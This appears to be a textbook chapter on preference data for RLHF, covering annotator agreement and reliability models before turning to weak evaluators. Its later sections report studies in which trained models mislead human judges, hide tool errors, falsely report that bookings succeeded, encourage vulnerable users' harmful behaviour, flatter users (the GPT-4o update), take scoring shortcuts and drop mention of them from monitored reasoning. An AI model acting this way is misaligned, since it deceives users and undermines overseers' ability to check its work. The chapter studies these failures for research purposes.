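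When there are no right answers to compare against, researchers can check annotators' consistency by repeating items without telling them, or by looking at the sequence of labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through seven batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. This suggests the annotators were repeating labels without much thought, although a batch of less varied items would also produce longer runs.

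*Order and framing effects* occur when the layout or wording of a question changes the answer. To detect them, researchers show a pair of responses in both orders or ask the same question in different words. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, found almost no overall lean towards the first or second response in 40,476 comparisons, though opposite leanings in different people could have cancelled out. Wording can matter more. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared people's harmfulness ratings for two prompts with the same meaning and found that the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, this evidence comes from only three pairs of prompts.

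*Real disagreement* remains when people judge carefully and consistently but want different things. It can be recognised when people repeat their own answers but differ from one another. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read samples of contested comparisons from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and classified the likely causes. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. Some prompts were ambiguous. For example, when told to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt.

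People may also have no preference. One annotator in Ghafouri and colleagues' data scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A "no preference" answer would probably have been more informative than any of these scores.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two people give the same label. Some of it is luck, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

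κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random, in the proportions they actually used.

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare a short and a long answer to 100 questions. They both choose the short answer 40 times and both choose the long one 30 times, so p_o is 0.70. Ana chooses short 60 times in all and Ben 50 times. By chance, they would both choose short in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and both choose long in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so p_e is 0.50. Then

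κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) sets out a conventional scale on which agreement is fair when kappa is above 0.2, moderate above 0.4, substantial above 0.6 and almost perfect above 0.8. These terms can mislead when one label is very common. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, annotators agreed 98.1% of the time on which variety of Arabic a response used, but kappa was only 0.419. Nearly all the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic, so chance alone would have produced about 96.8% agreement.

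For graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better", researchers often measure agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of the distance between the two answers. A disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

### How often people agree, with others and with themselves

Two more studies help show how much preference judgements vary. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare responses from HH-RLHF, a public, already labelled dataset from Anthropic. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later.

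| Judgements compared | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, MultiPref, unfiltered | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| Different people, HelpSteer2, unfiltered | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| Different people, HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Weighted kappa | 0.89 |
| Wu's participants and the existing HH-RLHF labels | Raw agreement | 56% |
| The same person after three days, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same response preferred | 68% |

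HelpSteer3-Preference scores so much higher partly because its designers filtered the labels. They collected three to five judgements per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped comparisons where even those three were far apart. This kind of selection can produce agreement even among random labels. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three always match, so keeping the best-matching three gives 100% agreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues say that filtering contributed to their score, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

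The 68% figure is what we would expect if each answer had an independent 20% chance of differing from the person's real preference, because two answers from the same person would then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical tastes who erred that often would also agree only 68% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of comparisons, compared with 60–75% in other work. Random error alone could produce agreement in the 60–75% range, so such rates don't prove that people want different things.

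This estimate of e is rough because it comes from only 75 repeated judgements and counts a change to "about the same" as an error. People were more consistent when they had first called a response "much" better (74%) than when they had called it "slightly" better (59%), though with so few judgements the difference could be chance. Other kinds of judgement may be more consistent. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators looking for annoying phrasing in research papers gave the same label to 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats.

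Few preference datasets include repeat judgements by the same person. Without them, Zhang, Wang and colleagues' classification shows that people had something to disagree about, such as length, but it can't show whether the same person would have chosen differently on another day.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

If some annotators make more mistakes than others, their votes should count for less. The difficulty is finding out who they are when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records by estimating the right answers and the error rates together. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to comparisons with three possible labels: first better, second better, or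 tie. It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess about the true label of each comparison, such as the share of votes for each label.
2. For each annotator j, estimate C_j(k | t), the probability of giving label k when the true label is t. This is the share of the annotator's labels that were k, with each comparison weighted by the current probability that its true label is t.
3. Estimate π(t), how common each true label is.
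4. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label in proportion to π(t) × Π_j C_j(y_j | t), where y_j is the label that annotator j gave.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time. Ana prefers the first answer, while the other two prefer the second. If both answers were equally likely to be better before the vote, the odds in favour of the first are now (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4. The first answer therefore has an 80% chance of being better, even though it lost the vote.

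Huang and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.646 for 227 annotators in MultiPref. The share of comparisons treated as ties and left out of training rose from 12% with equal votes to 29% when they accounted for reliability. They also gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. With these changes, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on an automatic test that corrects for length. Most other combinations of model and training method also improved, though a few scores fell slightly.

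The method assumes that each comparison has one true label. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter answer and 40% always prefer the longer one. The method will estimate that the shorter answer is always correct and that the other 40% are always wrong. Step 4 will then count their votes for a longer answer as evidence that the shorter one is better.

Removing inconsistent annotators can change whose values the data represents. In Ghafouri and colleagues' harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering produces better reward models.

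### Assuming that people are noisily rational

A different approach is to build error into the model of how people choose. In the *Boltzmann model*, a person chooses option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is the value of the option to that person and the sum covers all the options. The *rationality coefficient* β (unrelated to the β in the KL penalty) sets how reliably they choose the best one. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If one option is better by 1 point, the person chooses it 50% of the time when β is 0, 60% when β is 0.4, 73% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 5.

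The Boltzmann model also applies when the options are whole demonstrations, or moments at which to stop a robot, so one formula covers many forms of feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the model for cases where we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average. Of the models consistent with that average, it has the highest entropy, and in that sense adds no further assumptions.

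Comparisons alone can't determine β, because doubling every r and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that estimating β requires a calibration task with known rewards. Many designers set β to 1 instead. If everyone is equally reliable and comparisons are plentiful, a wrong value only rescales the scores. The error matters more when data is scarce, or when people or forms of feedback differ in reliability.

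Suppose a learner considers it equally likely that A is 1 point better than B or 1 point worse. After a person chooses A n_A times and B n_B times, the odds that A is better are exp(β(n_A − n_B)). If A is better but the person chooses it only 60% of the time, the true β is about 0.4, and B will win the majority of five answers about 32% of the time.

The parameter β describes how consistently people choose the better option. If B wins three of five votes against A, a learner that assumes β = 5 becomes 99% sure that B is better. With the correct β, it would be only 60% sure and could ask again. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 would be only 62% sure that A is better even if A won all five votes, so it would ask more questions than it needs to.

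Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated navigation tasks. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, so they recommend guessing low when in doubt. But a low guess also causes problems when the learner chooses which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons and poor at demonstrations, and a learner that assumed β = 1 for both chose its requests poorly.

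Ghosal and colleagues then had seven people give demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β from each person's performance on other tasks improved what the learner inferred from these demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people found easy. It also helped with simulated people who were short-sighted, but not with overoptimistic ones, because no value of β describes overoptimistic choices well.

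### Why averaging cures slips but not disagreement

The 60–40 vote for short answers over long ones could come from two different kinds of group. In the first, everyone prefers short answers but picks the long one by mistake 40% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time, and short answers will suit everybody. In the second, nobody makes mistakes and 40% of people really do prefer long answers. More votes will measure that split more precisely but won't reduce the disagreement.

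Suppose two groups compare short answers with long ones, and each group casts 60% of its votes for the short answers. In the first group, each person picks the short answer 60% of the time, independently on each vote. In the second, 60% of people always pick the short answer and the rest always pick the long one. A reward model trained on either group's votes learns to score short answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. Asking people twice would distinguish the groups, because people in the first would repeat their own choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while people in the second would always repeat it.

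Optimisation then amplifies this modest preference. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so a model that started by giving short and long answers equally often ends up giving short ones 98% of the time. If designers reduce the votes to a single majority label before training, the learned preference can be stronger still. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models separated contested pairs about as decisively as pairs on which people agreed, even when trained on every individual label.

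Random slips make preferences look weaker. If 30% of labels are reversed, a 73% preference appears as 59%, and the gap in scores shrinks from 1 to 0.37, though the better answer stays ahead. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping some of the labels at random. With the smaller model, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between chosen and rejected answers. Its accuracy at predicting choices declined much more slowly, so a designer who checked only accuracy might miss the problem. Swapping labels on the closest pairs, where real slips are probably most common, did far more damage than swapping the same number on easy ones.

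### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*. It includes who the annotator is, what mood they are in and which instructions they followed. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, a rule from the theory of voting:

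BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b P(a beats b)

where A is the set of outputs. An output's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the others.

If hidden context affects every output in the same random way, as independent mistakes might, the ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average value to people. The two rankings can differ when people want different things. In one example, a chatbot advises students on paying for college. Suppose 80% of users are well off and would gain 1 point from an answer that leaves out grants for poorer students, while the other 20% would gain 10 points from one that includes them. Including the grants is worth 2 points on average and leaving them out only 0.8, but 80% of users would vote to leave them out. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them, so no algorithm can always recover the average value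 from comparisons alone.

The Borda count doesn't always follow the majority either. Suppose there is a third kind of answer, a long one full of repetition. If 60% of people rank the answers short, long, repetitive, and 40% rank them long, repetitive, short, the short answer wins 60% of the time against each of the others. The long one wins 40% of the time against the short one and 100% of the time against the repetitive one, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore gives the long answer the highest score, although most people prefer the short one. The outcome depends partly on which other answers were in the comparisons.

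People who understood this could exploit it by misreporting their preferences. For example, someone who wanted long answers could claim to prefer even long, repetitive answers to short ones.

### Learning who wants what

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each output. In one version, each output has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

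P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ indicates that people's opinions of the output differ.

One test used HH-RLHF, a dataset that mixes judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. Some attempts to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer work by setting these two aims against each other. On a set of such attempts, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. One distributional model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, did so 32.1% of the time when it used average scores but 13.4% when it penalised answers with widely spread scores, so the improvement came from the penalty. With the penalty, the model was slightly less accurate than the standard one at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% against 68.2%.

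Knowing that users' tastes differ isn't enough to satisfy them all. If 60% of users prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, a chatbot that always gives short answers will satisfy 60% of them. One that gives short answers to a random 60% and long answers to the rest will satisfy only 52%. To satisfy more than 60%, a chatbot needs information about which users prefer which length.

Information about a user may not be enough to produce answers they prefer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared chatbot answers written with and without access to facts about the person asking. People preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the unpersonalised one in 41.9%. When the chatbot was told to use personal facts whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers selected questions for which the facts substantially changed the answer, so these results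 may not hold for ordinary questions. A reward model trained to recognise when people like personalisation predicted their stronger preferences with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for a language model judge without that training.

People also need to see answers that differ in the ways they care about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in five countries choose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones. Choices varied widely within every country, though some of that variation must be noise because each person's score averages a limited number of choices. In English, 21 language models' default answers covered only 41% of people's scores.

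When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, an average of only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. Fine-tuning on the usual sets barely moved a model towards any chosen set of values, while the varied sets produced win rates of around 70–90% against the original model. Another language model chose among the answers in this part of the study, so the results show the effect of more varied answers, not of human inconsistency.

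### Asking for reasons

Written reasons could help separate mistakes from differences in taste. An annotator who writes "too long" is expressing a preference that others may not share. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of annotators' explanations mentioned style, excluding length and complexity, which the researchers counted separately. They took this as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance had worked.

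People's explanations don't always reflect why they made a choice. After Wu's participants chose a response, they were sometimes shown the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked to justify it. They failed to detect 91% of 200 such swaps. One person had chosen an answer explaining how Venus came to be associated with the name Lucifer. They then praised the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

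The participants couldn't see both responses while writing, and some may have noticed the swap without objecting. The experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they never made, but it doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary. Reasons are therefore more useful for finding possible causes of disagreement than for proving them. Researchers can test a suspected cause by varying it, for example by shortening one response without changing its content.

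### Clearer guidelines and the cost of agreement

Clearer guidelines help when people are answering different questions. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give consistent answers, so asking them twice won't reveal the misunderstanding, but interviews may. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness (weighted kappa) rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the designers improved quality control and kept only the three ratings that agreed best. Because the ratings were selected for agreement, we can't tell how much of the increase came from better judgements.

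Pressure to agree can also hide legitimate differences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues dropped comparisons with large disagreements, partly because the disagreements suggested that the task was "overly subjective". That makes sense when judging whether a program runs, but when judging how long an answer should be, it removes the evidence that people differ. The resulting high kappa may give designers too much confidence in a single reward model.

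*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that whether selecting for agreement is justified depends on what designers want from annotators. For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose annotators partly for their agreement with one another or with its researchers, which is reasonable if annotators are meant to apply the company's standards. Anthropic mostly let the annotators for HH-RLHF interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, hoping to benefit from a wider range of views. Filtering would have excluded some of those views.

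Designers can require annotators to agree on some questions and let them differ on others. They might train annotators to apply the same standard of factual accuracy, ask separately about preferred length, and keep each vote with an anonymous code for the person who cast it. They can then use these votes if they later decide to offer short and long answers to different users.

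## When the evaluator cannot see what is wrong

Enough votes will usually outweigh people's random mistakes, but extra votes don't help when a wrong answer looks right to almost everyone. A *weak evaluator* lacks the skill, time or information to tell good outputs from bad ones that look good. A learner that trains on a weak evaluator's approval can get better at winning approval without getting better at the task.

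### Training on approval

Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of correct answers, 20% of plainly wrong ones and 95% of persuasive wrong ones. The persuasive ones might beat correct answers because they sound more certain. The learner gets a reward of 1 for each approval. If it makes an honest attempt at a question, gets it right with probability q and otherwise makes a plain mistake, its expected reward is

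0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q

This can't exceed 0.9, even when q is 1. A persuasive wrong answer earns 0.95, so training favours it even on questions the learner could answer correctly.

If the evaluator were harder to fool, and persuasive wrong answers won approval only 60% of the time, an honest attempt would earn more whenever q was above 57%. Training would then favour honest attempts at easy questions, but it would still favour persuasive wrong answers to hard ones, which are probably also the questions the evaluator finds hardest to check.

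Adding evaluators of the same kind makes the problem slightly worse. The table shows what happens if five of them vote independently.

| Answer | One evaluator approves | Majority of five approves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 99.1% |
| Plainly wrong | 20% | 5.8% |
| Persuasive but wrong | 95% | 99.9% |

The panel looks much more reliable than one person because it rejects nearly all the obvious mistakes, but it accepts almost every persuasive mistake.

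Approval rates can't reveal the problem either. Suppose 70% of a learner's answers are correct both before and after training, and the evaluator is equally careful throughout. Before training, 28% of the answers are plainly wrong and 2% are wrong but persuasive. After training, all the wrong answers are persuasive. Approval rises from 70.5% to 91.5%, and the share of answers that the evaluator misjudges rises from 14.5% to 35.5%.

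When people write the labels in advance, a learner is less able to gain from arguing persuasively for a wrong answer. If the label for a question is B, a brilliant argument for A scores no higher than a clumsy one. The label may be wrong, in which case the learner will copy the error, but nothing the learner writes can change the label. This protection depends on people writing the answers themselves. If they instead approve or compare a model's outputs in advance, their judgements reflect what they found convincing, and a reward model trained on those judgements can pass their weaknesses on to the learner.

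Overoptimisation of a reward model is a related problem, but people can often see that a high-scoring output is bad. In the cases discussed in this section, human evaluators would approve the bad output too.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which people judged video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

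The robot did not need to understand cameras or evaluators to learn this. The evaluators rewarded positions that looked like a grasp, including one that was not a grasp. The remedy was simple because the researchers found out what the evaluators were missing and could show it to them. It is harder to know what to show evaluators who are judging a long argument or a complicated program.

### Readers and programmers misled

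Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary feedback training makes language models harder for people to judge. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

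For the reading task, the researchers trained two models, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. The researchers didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the students, who had mostly relied on two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

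| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, people did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

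Inattention doesn't explain these results, though it does explain some of the careless approvals of coding agents' commands. Readers used the full three minutes with both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The change also wasn't due to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained.

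Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Training made them more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. In one case, a reader agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Wrong programs also became harder to read, so the students depended more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was harder to find than the one in the earlier model's wrong program for the same problem, which passed 58.3%.

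Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### When part of the record is hidden

Wen and colleagues' judges had all the relevant material but not enough time to check it. Someone using an agent that browses the web or runs commands may never see what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

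Let s be everything that happened in a run, G(s) its real value, and O(s) the part that the evaluator observes. The evaluator has to guess the rest. If B(s′ | o) is the probability that they give to s′ after observing o, the run looks to them as if it is worth

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

where the sum covers every run that might have happened. The designers want a high average G, but standard training on the evaluator's comparisons maximises the average G_obs. The evaluator overestimates a run by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs). This leads to two kinds of failure:

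- In *deceptive inflation*, the policy increases the average overestimate, so that its work looks better than it is.
- In *overjustification*, the policy gives up some real value to reduce the average underestimate. It pays a cost to make its work look good.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures compared with the best policy.

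"When Your AIs Deceive You" illustrates deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −5, because the user lacks the message that would help fix it. Half of all attempts succeed. If the user sees neither an error nor a success message, they think there is a 90% chance that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. They therefore assign an expected value of −0.5 to seeing no message.

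| What the agent does | Real average value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tries, and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0.5 | 2.75 |

Training selects the third policy, although the second is better for the user. This can happen even if the user isn't naive, because hiding a failure is rewarded more than showing it unless the user thinks there is at least an 80% chance that a failure has been hidden when none is shown.

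In Lang and colleagues' second example, an agent clutters its output with long logs. Suppose a successful installation normally produces no message, and the user thinks silence is equally likely to mean success or a hidden failure. A silent success is worth 6, but the user rates it at 0.5. If the agent prints a long log that proves it succeeded, and the effort of reading it subtracts 1, the result is worth 5 and the user rates it at 5, so training favours printing the log. The user has an accurate impression of the agent's work but is worse off than if they had trusted it.

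The analysis also shows that the problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and understood how the environment worked, because they would then value the policy correctly on average. In the first example, they would know that silence always meant a hidden failure, so hiding would earn −5 instead of −0.5. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. It is especially unlikely during training, because the policy keeps changing and the evaluator's knowledge of it goes out of date.

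Alternatively, designers who know what evaluators believe can try to work backwards from their judgements to the real values. This improved performance in Lang and colleagues' small experiments. But some observations leave the real values ambiguous, however many comparisons are collected. If a user who thinks success and failure are equally likely values silence at 0.5, success and failure might be worth 6 and −5, or 3 and −2. It is also hard to find out what real users believe about events they haven't seen.

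### Different treatment for different users

Language models can learn to hide failures in much the same way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip wasn't a good idea.

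Everyone who asks for a booking lacks information, but other weaknesses affect only some users, so the researchers also tested whether the model would learn to treat those users differently. In simulated therapy conversations, users described temptations such as drug use, violence or theft. A short background note implied that some were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others were independent. Only the first group gave good ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

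Vulnerable users can affect what a model learns even if they make up only 2% of users. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of independent users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% and 90%. If the model has to treat everyone alike, sound advice averages 79.0% approval and encouragement 11.6%. But if it can tell the groups apart, encouraging only the vulnerable users raises average approval to 80.2%. That overall gain is small, but approval triples in conversations with vulnerable users, so training strongly reinforces encouragement there.

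Such behaviour is also easy to miss. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of finding no vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

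The simulation probably made some of this easier to learn than it would be in practice, because the notes described each user's character, which a real chatbot would usually have to infer from what people wrote. Language models produced the simulated ratings, and the researchers don't present them as typical of real users. They argue only that a small minority of real people may rate answers this way. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit such a minority, but it doesn't establish how common these people are or how strongly their ratings affect a real product.

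### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to put pleasing people ahead of accuracy or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval by exploiting evaluators' quirks instead of giving better answers. The best-known case involved GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller of the company's two accounts. OpenAI trained its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that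 user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and most of the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results from users, and it released the update.

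The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

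OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for early user feedback. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully allow for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

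The user test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also been used in training. A model that had learned to win good ratings would therefore tend to pass. The expert testers gave the company different information. Users' feedback after release also helped to reveal the problem, since a person may like one flattering answer and still dislike a chatbot that keeps flattering them.

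Unlike the simulations, this evidence comes from a real product, but it isn't from an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings. The episode is therefore consistent with the explanation that training on approval causes sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

### Flattery, deference and shortcuts in newer models

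Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. These studies and the GPT-4o user test suggest that people often rate flattery highly, at least at first. Agreement can also look less like flattery, as when a coding agent follows a user's bad suggestion without praising it.

A Google DeepMind benchmark measures how much AI agents defer to a user's wrong advice. According to EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026), researchers took tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, and added plausible but wrong advice from the user. The share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only some of the loss.

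This result doesn't show that the model was seeking approval. It may have treated the advice as an instruction or failed to notice the error. But the consequences for training on user ratings could be similar. A user who suggests a method may approve the work because the agent followed it, so their rating can't correct their own mistake.

Current models also differ widely in how often they take a shortcut to a high score instead of doing a task as intended. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* reports that the AI security company Gray Swan compared 20 models and found a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures show why a result for one model may not hold for another, though they don't measure flattery or the effect of human feedback.

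### Training that affects written reasoning

A model can also learn to satisfy an automatic check without fixing the underlying problem. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. If the training signal also depends on this reasoning, the model may learn to leave those signs out.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), estimates this effect from a small existing training run that didn't contribute to any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the model's reasoning, fell by 61%. But features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

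If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a similar run where the training signal had no access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in the main run, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The case shows that when a training signal depends on what a model discloses, training can reduce the disclosure without reducing the behaviour. The signal was automated, so this isn't evidence about human judgement, but a person who gave low ratings whenever an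 agent admitted a mistake might have the same effect.

Williams and colleagues trained models without written reasoning. When they later gave the trained models a private space to reason in, the models often wrote justifications for the harmful actions that training had rewarded. This is another reason to be careful with written reasoning, since it may sound sincere and still be a poor guide to why the model acted as it did.

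### How far the results apply

Most of the human evidence comes from a study by Wen and colleagues, which used 45 judges, two tasks and language models with about 7 billion parameters. Those models were far weaker than current ones. Many developers also now train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers are checked automatically. The reward then depends less on what people find convincing, although the programming result shows that automatic checks can be weak too.

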